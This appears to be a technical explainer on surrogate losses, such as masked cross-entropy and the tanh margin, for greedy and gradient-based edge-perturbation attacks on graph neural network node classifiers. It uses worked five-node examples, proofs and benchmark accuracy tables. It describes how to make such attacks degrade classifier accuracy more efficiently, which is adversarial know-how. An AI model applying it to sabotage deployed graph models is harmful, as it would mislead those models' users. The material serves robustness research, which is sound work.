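CE rises when the true class becomes less likely, while NCE rises when its strongest rival becomes more likely. Adding the two gives the raw margin. With two classes, the derivative of NCE with respect to the true class's logit is −p, where p is the probability of the true class, so NCE weights a node by p, while CE weights it by 1 − p. NCE therefore gives more weight to nodes where the model is more confident in the true class, which is the opposite of what an attacker with a small budget needs.

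NCE has a further drawback with more than two classes, because the strongest wrong class can gain probability from the other wrong classes as well as from the true class. The loss can therefore rise without the strongest wrong class getting any closer to overtaking the true class.

The other loss, the ELU margin, is named after the exponential linear unit, a function used inside neural networks. It equals −m for a correctly classified node and 1 − e^m for a misclassified one. The weight is 1 for every correctly classified node, as in CW. For a misclassified node it is e^m, which shrinks gradually past the boundary instead of dropping straight to zero.

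For the five nodes, the weights are:

| Node | Logit margin m | CE | Raw margin | CW | NCE | ELU margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |

NCE gives E almost twice the weight of C, whereas CE strongly favours C. In the five-edge example, an attacker using NCE would also put every edge at E. The first edge at E scores 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.59, compared with 0.33 for an edge at D and 0.16 for one at C. After five edges, when E's margin has fallen to 1, another edge at E would still score 0.44.

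The ELU margin leads to the same choice because it gives C, D and E equal weight, but it differs from CW after a node flips. If C's margin falls to −0.1, its CW weight drops to zero, but its ELU weight is still 0.90. The attacker therefore keeps some incentive to push C further from the boundary, where later edge changes are less likely to make it correct again. This incentive is almost gone for a node as badly misclassified as A.

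### Attacked nodes and accuracy

Geisler and colleagues checked how an attack with the CW loss distributes its edge budget, using the same one-layer, directed GCN they had used for CE. The attacker mostly left misclassified nodes alone, as intended. The correctly classified nodes it attacked had roughly the same distribution of confidence margins as all correctly classified nodes had before the attack. If half of the correct nodes had margins above 0.9, for example, about half of the edges would go to such nodes. Equal weights should produce this result if confident nodes respond to a new edge about as strongly as others do. The attack did not put its entire budget on confident nodes, the worst case, but it also did not favour the nodes that are much easier to flip.

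The effect on accuracy was correspondingly modest. Geisler and colleagues attacked a standard GCN on Cora ML, which classified 82.7% of the test nodes correctly before the attack. After greedy FGSM, its accuracy was:

| Budget (share of edges) | CE | Raw margin | CW | NCE | ELU margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| 5% | 77.1% | 75.1% | 75.7% | 77.6% | 75.0% |
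| 10% | 73.6% | 69.6% | 70.9% | 73.1% | 69.3% |

With a budget of 1%, the CW loss did no better than CE. NCE was the weakest of the five losses, as expected given its preference for confident nodes. At 5% and 10%, CW was clearly stronger than CE, probably because the attacker could change several edges for a single node and so flip the predictions for some of the more confident nodes. The ELU margin gained even more from large budgets. Under PGD, CW was weaker than CE, and at 10% the GCN kept an accuracy of 75.1% with CW and 72.0% with CE. Accuracy under PGD also fluctuated from step to step with CW.

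More surprisingly, the raw margin did slightly more damage than CW under greedy FGSM, even though it keeps rewarding attacks on misclassified nodes. The order was the same on Citeseer, with smaller differences. One reason may be that only about 17% of the nodes on Cora ML start out misclassified. If these nodes have equal weight and respond like the others, they would attract about a sixth of the edges, so ignoring them frees little of the budget. CW then spreads the freed edges over easy and hard nodes alike. The raw margin also pushes newly flipped nodes well past the boundary, so later edges are less likely to bring them back. The ELU margin gives similar protection without rewarding attacks on badly misclassified nodes, and it matched or slightly beat the raw margin at 5% and 10%.

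## Masked cross-entropy and the tanh margin: losses centred on the decision boundary

Cross-entropy (CE) gives most weight to nodes the model already gets wrong, and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss gives very secure nodes as much weight as fragile ones. With a small budget, an attacker would do better to concentrate on nodes like C in the five-node example, which the model only just gets right. Geisler and colleagues proposed two losses that do this. Masked cross-entropy (MCE) leaves out misclassified nodes and gives more weight to correctly classified nodes when the model is less confident about them. The tanh margin gives the most weight to nodes at the decision boundary and less to nodes further away on either side. They also listed the properties that a loss for global attacks should have, and proved that under two simplifying assumptions a loss with these properties leads the attacker to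 the best possible set of nodes.

### Masked cross-entropy

MCE is the average CE of the nodes that the model still classifies correctly. If V⁺ is the set of these nodes and |V⁺| is their number,

MCE = (1/|V⁺|) · Σ −log p_y, summed over the nodes in V⁺

The attacker updates V⁺ after every change to the graph. A node drops out of the average when its prediction becomes wrong and returns if a later edge makes the prediction right again.

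For a node in V⁺, the derivative with respect to the true class's logit is the CE derivative divided by |V⁺|:

∂MCE/∂z_y = −(1 − p_y) / |V⁺|

A misclassified node has zero weight. Dividing by |V⁺| scales all the weights equally, so it doesn't affect which edge greedy FGSM chooses. Before this division, nodes A to E have weights of 0, 0, 0.45, 0.18 and 0.02, so C has 69% of the total, compared with 20% under CE.

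If the model gets every attacked node wrong, V⁺ is empty and the average is undefined. In that case, PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.nn.models.rbcd_attack*, part of a GNN library, uses the ordinary CE of all attacked nodes. MCE is the library's default loss for greedy attacks.

### The tanh margin

The other loss applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, to the negative logit margin:

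tanh margin = tanh(−m)

It is close to −1 for a secure correct prediction, 0 on the decision boundary and close to 1 for a confident error. The derivative of tanh(x) is 1 − tanh²(x), so

∂tanh(−m)/∂z_y = −(1 − tanh²(m))

The square makes the sign of m irrelevant, so a node's weight depends only on its distance from the boundary.

| Node | Logit margin m | Prediction | MCE weight (before averaging) | Tanh margin | Tanh margin weight |
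|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | wrong | 0 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| B | −0.5 | wrong | 0 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.2 | right | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.96 |
| D | 1.5 | right | 0.18 | −0.91 | 0.18 |
| E | 4 | right | 0.02 | −0.999 | 0.001 |

The two losses differ most on B, which is narrowly misclassified. MCE gives it no weight, while the tanh margin gives it more than four times the weight of D. If one edge would lower B's margin by 0.5 and another would lower C's by 0.4, the tanh margin scores them 0.39 and 0.38, so greedy FGSM chooses the edge at B, which causes no new error. The attack soon corrects this mistake, because B's margin is now −1 and its weight has fallen to 0.42. A second edge like the first would score only 0.21, so the attacker chooses the edge at C next.

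The five-edge example used for the CW loss shows a larger difference. Each new edge there lowers C's margin by 0.3, D's by 0.4 or E's by 0.6, and the attacker can add five:

| Loss | Edges chosen by greedy FGSM | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CW | five at E | 60% |
| Tanh margin | five at C | 40% |
| MCE | one at C, four at D | 20% |

MCE gives the best result possible with five edges. It drops C from the loss once C flips, and D's weight grows as D approaches the boundary, so the attacker keeps attacking D until it flips too. With the tanh margin, another edge at C still scores 0.30 after C has flipped, while an edge at D scores 0.07. The attacker therefore pushes C's margin down to −1.3 and never attacks D.

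The example makes the tanh margin look worse than it usually would, because D is much further from the boundary than C. A graph with thousands of nodes would usually contain other nodes as fragile as C. If one of them started with the same margin as C and responded to edges in the same way, the attacker would switch to it after two edges at C.

Both losses also depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit doesn't change any predictions, but it raises the ratio of C's weight to D's from 2.5 to 8.5 under MCE and from 5 to 87 under the tanh margin. Both losses therefore put a larger share of their weight on nodes near the boundary when the model produces larger logits.

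### The value of the loss and its gradient

Halving the tanh margin and adding one half gives the sigmoid of −2m, a smoothed 0/1 loss that rises from 0 to 1 as the prediction goes from right to wrong. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) uses a sigmoid in a similar way for nodes that can have several labels at once.

Because of this resemblance, the average tanh margin follows accuracy much better than the average CE does. The table applies both boundary-focused losses to the changes that exposed the problem with CE:

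| Change to the nodes | MCE | Average tanh margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | −0.13 | 60% |
| C's margin falls to −0.1 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 40% |
| A's margin falls to −10 | 0.27 | −0.13 | 60% |
| A's margin falls to −10 and B's rises to 0.5 | 0.32 | −0.31 | 80% |

The tanh margin rises when C flips, barely moves when A gets worse, and falls when the model gets B right. MCE moves the wrong way when C flips and when B becomes correct. It falls from 0.27 to 0.11 when C flips, even though the attack has succeeded, because C's loss, the largest of the three, drops out of the average. It rises when B becomes correct because B adds a large loss.

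The gradient of MCE still points the attacker towards C, and greedy FGSM uses only the gradient. But an attacker who picks the best of several finished graphs should not compare them by MCE.

### Two sets of requirements

Geisler and colleagues state their requirements in terms of the derivative of the surrogate loss L′ with respect to the true class's logit and how that derivative varies with the confidence margin ψ. A more negative derivative means a stronger incentive to attack the node.

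Their first definition has two properties:

- **(I)** Misclassified nodes have no gradient: ∂L′/∂z_y = 0 for ψ < 0.
- **(II)** Among correctly classified nodes, the gradient is stronger the closer a node is to the boundary: ∂L′/∂z_y is lower at ψ₀ than at ψ₁ whenever 0 < ψ₀ < ψ₁.

The second definition relaxes the first, so that the attacker can push a node a safe distance past the boundary:

- **(A)** The loss levels off for confident errors: L′ approaches a finite value as ψ approaches −1.
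- **(B)** The gradient is strongest near the boundary on both sides: ∂L′/∂z_y is lower at ψ₀ than at ψ₁, and negative at both, whenever 0 < ψ₀ < ψ₁ < 1 or −1 < ψ₁ < ψ₀ < 0.

No loss can fully satisfy both definitions, because (I) requires a zero gradient on misclassified nodes and (B) requires a negative one. Geisler and colleagues introduced the relaxed version mainly for projected gradient descent, where a node that no longer has any weight in the loss can become correctly classified again.

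Property (A) limits how much the attacker can gain from any one node. Under the tanh margin, a node can add at most 2 to the total loss, however far its margin m falls. About three quarters of that comes from lowering m from 1 to −1.

### Seven losses compared

With two classes, p_y equals (1 + ψ)/2, so we can check each loss directly. In the table, p stands for p_y, and "partly" means a loss has the property only approximately or only on one side of the boundary.

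| Loss | Weight if right | Weight if wrong | (I) | (II) | (A) | (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 1 − p | 1 − p | no | yes | no | partly |
| Raw margin | 1 | 1 | no | no | no | no |
| CW | 1 | 0 | yes | no | yes | no |
| NCE | p | p | partly | no | yes | partly |
| ELU margin | 1 | e^m | partly | no | yes | partly |
| MCE | 1 − p | 0 | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Tanh margin | 1 − tanh²(m) | 1 − tanh²(m) | partly | yes | yes | yes |

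Only CW and MCE fully satisfy (I), because they give misclassified nodes no weight. NCE, the ELU margin and the tanh margin partly satisfy it, because their weights on these nodes shrink towards zero as the error becomes more confident. CE increases the weight as the error grows, and the raw margin never reduces it.

For (II), CE and MCE give each correctly classified node a weight of (1 − ψ)/2, which falls linearly from one half at the boundary to zero at ψ = 1, as the property requires. The raw margin, CW and the ELU margin give every correctly classified node the same weight. Under NCE the weight is (1 + ψ)/2, which rises with the margin.

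For (A), as the probability p of a node's true class approaches zero, its CE (−log p) and −m grow without limit. NCE approaches log 1 = 0, and the ELU and tanh margins both approach 1. CW and MCE exclude the node, so making the error more confident doesn't increase either loss.

Property (B) concerns both sides of the boundary. CE and MCE have the right shape on the correct side, but on the wrong side CE's weight grows with distance and MCE's is zero. NCE and the ELU margin have the right shape only on the wrong side. The raw margin and CW are flat on both. The weight under the tanh margin, written in terms of ψ, is

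((1 − ψ²) / (1 + ψ²))²

This is highest at ψ = 0 and falls steadily in both directions, so the tanh margin is the only one of the seven that fully satisfies (B).

Geisler and colleagues' own table differs only in listing NCE as satisfying property (II). This appears to be a mistake, since NCE gives the most weight to the most secure nodes. Their entry for (B) also suggests an error. NCE has the right shape on the wrong side, so it would satisfy (B) completely if it also satisfied (II), but they mark (B) as only partly satisfied.

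### More than two classes

With more than two classes, MCE no longer fully satisfies (II), because its gradient, like that of CE, depends on p_y and not on the margin. Take two correctly classified nodes, F and G, in a five-class problem, with the true class listed first:

| Node | Class probabilities | ψ | m | MCE weight | Tanh margin weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.40, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
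| G | 0.50, 0.44, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

G is much closer to the boundary, but MCE gives more weight to F because F's true class has the lower probability. The tanh margin compares the true class only with the highest-scoring other class, and it correctly gives more weight to G.

Geisler and colleagues note that MCE satisfies (II) exactly only with two classes, but they treat CE as fully satisfying it. The same restriction applies to CE, because the two losses have the same gradient on correctly classified nodes apart from a common factor.

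MCE can misrank nodes whose probabilities are spread over many classes, but it never gives more weight to a node whose true class has a probability above one half than to a node on the boundary. On the boundary, the true class is tied with a rival, so its probability is at most one half and the node's weight is at least 0.5. When the true class has a probability above one half, the weight is below 0.5.

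Strictly speaking, the tanh margin has a similar problem, because the definitions measure distance in probabilities while the loss uses logits. Suppose there are nine classes, and the model gives one node's true class a probability of 0.2 and each rival 0.1. The node's confidence margin is 0.10, its logit margin is 0.69 and its weight is 0.64. For another node, the model gives the true class 0.56 and one rival almost all of the remaining 0.44. This node's confidence margin is slightly larger, at 0.12, but its logit margin is only 0.24, so its weight is higher, at 0.94.

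The tanh margin ranks these two nodes in the wrong order when measured by ψ, but it always satisfies (II) and (B) when measured by m, for any number of classes. The logit margin is probably the better guide to how many edges a node needs, because the last layer of a GCN computes the logits as a weighted sum over neighbours, and each new neighbour adds a term to that sum.

### Why the smallest margins should come first

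Geisler and colleagues prove that attacking the most fragile nodes first is the best strategy under two assumptions, though it is not always best. Let Δᵥ be the number of edge changes needed to change the predicted class of node v.

- **Assumption 1:** The attacked nodes are independent. A node's receptive field is the part of the graph that can influence its prediction, and the receptive fields of the attacked nodes do not overlap.
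- **Assumption 2:** The cost of flipping a node depends only on its margin and grows with it: Δᵥ = g(|ψᵥ|) for some increasing function g.

The attacker takes the nodes in order of ∂L′/∂z_y, starting with the most negative, and makes Δᵥ changes for each until the budget runs out. According to Proposition 1, if the loss satisfies (I) and (II), this attack achieves the highest 0/1 loss possible within the budget.

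The proof relies on every flipped node adding exactly one error. An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget should therefore flip the nodes that need the least perturbation. If some nodes counted for more than others, it might be better to flip a node that needs more perturbation.

The formal proof is an exchange argument. If the correctly classified nodes are numbered from the smallest margin to the largest, their costs are also in increasing order, by Assumption 2. If a plan flips k nodes within the budget but these are not the first k on the list, it includes some node w from further down and leaves out some node q from among the first k. Replacing w with q keeps the number of errors the same and cannot raise the cost, because q has the smaller margin. Repeating the exchange turns the plan into one that flips exactly the first k nodes, still within the budget. An attacker who works down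 the list from the top therefore flips at least k nodes. Assumption 1 ensures that the costs add up and that flipping one node doesn't change the cost of another.

In the five-edge example, C takes one edge to misclassify, D four and E seven. With a budget of eight, an attacker could get C and E misclassified, but targeting C and D gives the same number of errors with only five edges.

The two properties put the nodes in the right order. Under (II), correctly classified nodes with smaller margins come first. Under (I), misclassified nodes have a derivative of zero and go to the end of the list, provided that every correctly classified node has a negative derivative, as it does under MCE. For the five nodes, the losses give these orders:

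| Loss | Order of attack |
|---|---|
| MCE | C, D, E |
| CW | C, D and E tied |
| CE | A, B, C, D, E |
| Tanh margin | C, B, D, A, E |

CE starts with the two nodes that cannot add an error, and CW does not determine the order. Either could still do well on a particular graph, but neither has a guarantee. The proposition doesn't cover the tanh margin either, because B comes before D. Geisler and colleagues justify the relaxed definition by how attacks behave in practice rather than by a similar proof.

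The proposition also concerns the choice of nodes, whereas greedy FGSM chooses edges. It assumes that the attacker knows how to flip each node's prediction with the fewest edge changes and finishes one node before starting the next. Greedy FGSM can leave a node before its prediction flips if an edge elsewhere has a higher score.

### Do the attacked nodes stay independent?

Geisler and colleagues make Assumption 1 for large graphs and very small budgets, where each receptive field is a negligible part of the graph. A rough calculation for Cora ML shows how small the budget must be. Nodes have 5.7 neighbours on average, so a two-layer GCN's receptive field, which covers nodes up to two steps away, contains very roughly 30 nodes. If an attacker used a 1% budget to attack 80 nodes with one edge each, their receptive fields would need about 2,400 of the graph's 2,810 nodes to avoid overlapping,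 so some overlap is almost certain. With a 0.1% budget, the receptive fields of eight attacked nodes would need only about 240 nodes.

A larger graph solves the problem only if the budget shrinks relative to the number of nodes. If the budget stays at the same percentage, the number of attacked nodes grows along with the graph.

Overlap can help the attacker, since one edge may help to flip two nodes. But it also means that the number of edges needed to flip several nodes is no longer the sum of the numbers needed for each. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) even shows two edge flips that each lower the attack loss alone but raise it together, and reports that this happens with many edges.

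### Does the margin determine the cost?

Assumption 2 has direct support for nodes near the boundary. Geisler and colleagues found that, for a two-layer GCN on Cora ML, the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins each needed exactly one edge change. That is about 640 nodes, eight times the number of edges in a 1% budget. Even if the figure includes the nearly 500 nodes that the model probably misclassifies before the attack, about 150 correctly classified nodes remain, almost twice the budget.

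The order within this group hardly matters, because attacking any of its nodes uses the same amount of the budget. The attacker only has to choose nodes from the group. CE fails to do this because it chooses misclassified nodes, and CW because it chooses confident ones. A small misranking, such as the one MCE makes between F and G, may therefore do no harm when the budget is small.

*Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* provides a broader test. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest number of edge changes that would make a model misclassify each of 250 randomly chosen test nodes. Their method searches for an attack within a trial budget, then lowers that budget if the attack succeeds and raises it if it fails. Against a GCN, the totals were:

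| Graph | Edge changes for 250 nodes | Average per node |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 330 | 1.3 |
| Pubmed | 348 | 1.4 |
| Citeseer | 444 | 1.8 |
| Polblogs | 1,961 | 7.8 |

The search may miss an attack that needs fewer changes, so these are upper bounds. On the three citation graphs, most nodes took few changes to flip. Nodes in Polblogs, a social network with many more connections per node, took far more.

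Zhang and colleagues sorted the nodes by the number of changes each needed and divided them into ten equal groups. The average probability of the predicted class rose from the groups that needed the fewest changes to those that needed the most. This supports the idea that nodes classified with higher confidence need more changes on average, although the probability of the predicted class is not quite the same as the margin.

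The number of edges an attack needed also rose with the target node's degree, its number of neighbours. In a GCN, a new neighbour is one of five terms in the weighted sum if the node already has three neighbours, counting the node itself, but one of 101 if it already has 99. Attacks on two nodes with the same margin can therefore need very different numbers of edges, which contradicts the strict form of Assumption 2.

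Suppose D had many neighbours and needed eight edges, while E had only one neighbour and needed four. With five edges, the attacker could flip both C and E. Going by margin alone, they would flip C and use the other four on D without flipping it.

Greedy FGSM scores an edge by both the weight the loss gives the node at its current margin and how strongly the node's logits respond to the edge. The response partly makes up for differences in degree, but the weight can still have a larger effect. Under the tanh margin, an edge that lowered E's margin by 4.1, enough to flip E's prediction by itself, would score only 0.005. An edge that lowered D's margin by 0.4 would score 0.07, even though flipping D's prediction takes four such edges.

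Geisler and colleagues also give a version of the proposition in which Assumption 2 holds only on average. The expected number of edges needed to flip a node must rise with its margin, and the attacker must continue with each chosen node until it flips. They conclude that the same order then maximises the expected number of errors. This version allows for differences in node degree, but the conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose the attacker has one edge left, one node always needs two edges, and a node with a larger margin needs either one or four with equal probability. The first node needs fewer edges on average, 2 against 2.5, but one edge can never flip it, while the other node flips half the time. The problem matters only when the budget is nearly used up, so it has little effect when the budget is much larger than the number of edges any single node needs.

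Zhang and colleagues also found that the closest rival class is often not the easiest to reach, so the margin can underestimate how vulnerable a node is. They therefore tried one step towards every wrong class and started the search in the most promising direction. This reduced the total number of edge changes for Cora by 9%, from 364 to 330, but by less than 4% for each of the other three graphs.

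## Why boundary-focused losses lower accuracy more under greedy FGSM

Greedy FGSM changes one edge at a time and recalculates every node's weight before it chooses the next edge. Masked cross-entropy (MCE) works especially well with this procedure. On a standard GCN, it lowers accuracy about twice as much as cross-entropy (CE) with the same number of edge changes. Running the attack on the five example nodes shows where the difference comes from.

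### Three flips on five nodes

Suppose that each edge flip lowers one node's margin by 1 and affects no other node, and that the attacker can always find another such edge at any node. Unlike in the earlier five-edge example, all nodes respond equally, so an edge's score is the weight the loss gives to its node. The attacker can flip three edges. The best plan is to flip one at C, lowering its margin from 0.2 to −0.8, and two at D, lowering its margin from 1.5 to −0.5. Accuracy then falls from 60% to 20%.

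The table shows the weights before each flip, the node with the highest weight and the accuracy after the flip:

| Loss | Flip | A | B | C | D | E | Node attacked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 1 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.02 | A | 60% |
| CE | 2 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.02 | A | 60% |
| CE | 3 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.02 | A | 60% |
| NCE | 1 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.98 | E | 60% |
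| NCE | 2 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.95 | E | 60% |
| NCE | 3 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.88 | E | 60% |
| MCE | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.02 | C | 40% |
| MCE | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 | D | 40% |
| MCE | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.02 | D | 20% |
| Tanh margin | 1 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.001 | C | 40% |
| Tanh margin | 2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.001 | B | 40% |
| Tanh margin | 3 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.001 | C | 40% |

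With CE, the attacker uses all three flips on A, which was already misclassified. A larger budget wouldn't help, because each flip raises A's weight further above the others. With NCE, all three flips go to E. E's weight falls with each flip, but at the last flip it is still 0.88, which is higher than D's. E's margin ends at 1, so the attack causes no error.

With MCE, the attacker follows the best plan. With the tanh margin, the attacker also targets C first, but C still has a weight of 0.56 after its prediction becomes wrong, three times the weight of D. The attacker therefore uses the other two flips to push B and C further past the boundary. B, now at −1.5, and D, at 1.5, would tie for a fourth flip. Depending on how the attacker breaks the tie, accuracy reaches 20% after five or six flips instead of three.

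Under the other three losses, some nodes are tied for the highest weight at the start. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss gives C, D and E each a weight of 1, so the attacker may follow the best plan or waste all three flips on E. If the attacker breaks ties at random, the average accuracy after three flips is 39%, and about 15% of attacks cause no new error. The ELU margin gives the same result, because its weights for misclassified nodes are always below 1. Under the raw margin, all five nodes are tied throughout, and the average accuracy is 48%.

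### How masking helps a greedy attack

Masking finds the best plan here only because the attacker recalculates the weights after each flip. If the attacker calculated them once and flipped the three highest-scoring edges, MCE would put all three flips at C, because each edge there would score 0.45 and the best edge at D only 0.18. Accuracy would then fall only to 40%. Recalculating after the first flip removes C from the loss and makes D the easiest remaining target. The next recalculation raises D's weight from 0.18 to 0.38, so the attacker finishes with D before moving to E. Under CE, recalculation only strengthens the preference for A.

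Once C is misclassified, with a margin of −0.8, it has no weight in MCE, so the attacker has no reason to lower its margin further. This is safe in a greedy attack because the edge that flipped C stays in the graph at full strength unless removing it scores higher than every other possible change, and C contributes nothing to that score while it is misclassified. Geisler and colleagues note that greedy attacks rarely reverse a flip. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can weaken an edge after it has caused a misclassification, which removes much of MCE's advantage under PGD.

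A later flip elsewhere in the graph can make C correct again. Suppose that the second flip at D also raised C's margin by 1, back to 0.2. C would return to the loss with a weight of 0.45, far above E's 0.02, and the attacker would use the next flip to make C wrong again. This repair takes one flip, which the attacker makes only when it is needed. The tanh margin leads the attacker to make such flips in advance. After three flips C's margin is −1.8, so the same disturbance would leave it at −0.8 and still misclassified. Which approach needs fewer flips depends on how often edges interfere with one another.

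When an attack flips several edges per round, the mask can be slightly out of date. PyTorch Geometric recalculates the mask from the current predictions each time the attack evaluates the loss, but all flips in a round share the same mask. The attacker may therefore add a second edge to a node when the first was enough to get it misclassified.

### Edges that affect two nodes

The simulation makes CE look useless, which it isn't in practice. One reason is the spillover between the two ends of an undirected edge.

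Suppose now that each new edge lowers the margins of both its ends by 1, and that the attacker can add each edge only once. An edge's score is the sum of the weights of its two ends. Starting again from the original margins, the attacker chooses these edges:

| Flip | CE | Accuracy | MCE | Accuracy | Tanh margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B | 60% | C–D | 40% | B–C | 40% |
| 2 | A–C | 40% | D–E | 20% | C–D | 40% |
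| 3 | B–C | 40% | E with A, B or C | 20% | B–D | 20% |

With CE, the attacker again starts with the two nodes that are already wrong. A still has the highest weight in the second round, but the edge A–B is no longer available, so the attacker joins A to C. A contributes 0.98 of this edge's score of 1.43 and C contributes 0.45, but the new error is at C. The third edge pushes B and C further down and causes no new error.

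MCE needs only two edges to flip both C and D. The tanh margin needs three, compared with five or six when each edge affected only one node. With the tanh margin, the attacker adds the edge C–D mainly for its effect on C, which is already misclassified, but the edge also lowers D's margin to 0.5. D then has a weight of 0.79, and the next edge flips it.

Real edges don't always help the attack at both ends, since joining two nodes of the same class can make both predictions more secure. But the example suggests why CE causes some errors in an undirected graph, and why the tanh margin can come close to MCE.

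### Results on Cora ML and Citeseer

Geisler and colleagues also ran greedy FGSM with the two boundary-focused losses against the standard GCN on Cora ML, which started at 82.7%. With a budget of 10% of the edges, or about 800 flips, the seven losses compare as follows:

| Loss | Accuracy after the attack | Drop in percentage points | Drop relative to CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 73.6% ± 0.4 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
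| NCE | 73.1% ± 0.4 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| CW | 70.9% ± 0.5 | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| Raw margin | 69.6% ± 0.4 | 13.1 | 1.4 |
| ELU margin | 69.3% ± 0.4 | 13.4 | 1.5 |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% ± 0.2 | 17.4 | 1.9 |
| MCE | 64.1% ± 0.3 | 18.6 | 2.0 |

MCE lowered accuracy about twice as much as CE did. CE still lowered it much more than DICE, an attack that uses the labels but no gradients. DICE removes random edges between nodes of the same class and adds random edges between nodes of different classes. With the same budget, it lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points.

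The two boundary-focused losses also had the largest drops at smaller budgets and on Citeseer, where the GCN started at 71.6%. The drops, in percentage points, were:

| Loss | Cora ML, 1% of edges | Cora ML, 5% | Citeseer, 1% | Citeseer, 5% | Citeseer, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 1.3 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| NCE | 0.9 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| CW | 1.3 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Raw margin | 1.4 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 11.6 |
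| ELU margin | 1.3 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 12.0 |
| Tanh margin | 2.6 | 11.0 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 14.7 |
| MCE | 3.2 | 11.4 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 14.2 |

On both graphs, MCE lowered accuracy more with 5% of the edges than CE did with 10%. On Cora ML, for example, accuracy fell to 71.3% with MCE at 5% and to 73.6% with CE at 10%.

The figures are averages over three random seeds, each with its own split into training, validation and test nodes. Geisler and colleagues typically give an error of three standard errors of the mean. Three runs are too few to estimate that error precisely, but MCE's lead over all five older losses is larger than the error bars at every budget in the two tables. The order of MCE and the tanh margin is less certain. MCE was clearly ahead on Cora ML at 10%, by 1.2 points, but the error bars overlap in the other five comparisons, and the tanh margin was slightly ahead on Citeseer at 10%.

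The gap between the two losses was larger in the simulation with one-ended edges, at 20% versus 40%, partly because that simulation, like the earlier five-edge example, had only one node as fragile as C.

### New errors per edge

The drops also give a rough idea of how efficiently the attacker uses each edge. Cora ML has seven classes, and Geisler and colleagues set aside 20 nodes per class for training and the same number for validation, which leaves about 2,500 test nodes. The approximate numbers of new errors are then:

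| Budget | Edges changed | New errors with CE | New errors with MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 33 | 81 |
| 5% | 400 | 140 | 290 |
| 10% | 800 | 230 | 470 |

With the smallest budget, the attacker using MCE causes about one new error per edge on average, though some edges may flip several nodes and others none. This fits the earlier finding that there are more correctly classified nodes that a single edge can flip than edges in a 1% budget.

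At a 10% budget, MCE causes only about 0.6 errors per edge. By then the attacker has used up many of the easiest nodes and needs several edges to change a single prediction, as with D in the simulation. CE also becomes less efficient, falling from about 0.4 errors per edge to 0.3. The ratio between the two losses falls from 2.5 to 2.0 as the budget grows from 1% to 10%, although the ratio at 1% is less reliable because CE lowers accuracy so little there.

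### No strict ranking of the three groups

The boundary-focused losses ranked first and second in all six comparisons. The other two groups overlap in how much they lowered accuracy. In the group that rewards low margins, the raw margin lowered accuracy on Cora ML by 13.1 points at a 10% budget, and CE lowered it by 9.1. CW and NCE, the group that favours confident nodes, fell between them. On Citeseer, both CW and NCE lowered accuracy more than CE at every budget.

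CE is therefore an easy baseline to beat. Compared with the best older loss, the ELU margin, MCE's accuracy drop at a 10% budget was only 39% larger on Cora ML and 18% larger on Citeseer. MCE's advantage is greater when the attack changes fewer edges. At 1% on Cora ML, its drop was still more than twice that of the raw margin, the best older loss in that setting.

The simulation also predicts that the raw margin beats CE. The raw margin's equal weights give the attacker a chance of choosing C, while CE always puts A first. But CW beats the raw margin in the simulation, unlike in the experiments at 5% and 10%. The simulation exaggerates the benefit of ignoring nodes that are misclassified from the start, because they make up two of its five nodes, a much larger share than on Cora ML.

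### The claim of gains above 200%

Geisler and colleagues write that their losses "can double the attack strength" and that accuracy drops twice as much with MCE as with CE under FGSM. Both statements fit the results on Cora ML. Elsewhere they report that, in a greedy attack, MCE "comes with gains of more than 200% in strength".

The last claim refers to a figure for a standard GCN on PubMed, not to the results on Cora ML or Citeseer. Geisler and colleagues used a slightly different attack there, greedy randomized block coordinate descent (GR-BCD), because greedy FGSM needs too much memory on PubMed. In each round, GR-BCD draws a random set of node pairs, computes derivatives only for those pairs and flips the best ones. On PubMed it considers up to 2.5 million pairs per round, a little over 1% of all pairs. With a budget of 10% and 500 rounds, it flips about nine edges per round.

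GR-BCD's use of random subsets doesn't seem to weaken the attack. On Cora ML, with MCE and a 10% budget, GR-BCD lowered accuracy to 62.2% and greedy FGSM lowered it to 64.1%. On Citeseer, they lowered it to 55.0% and 57.4%, respectively.

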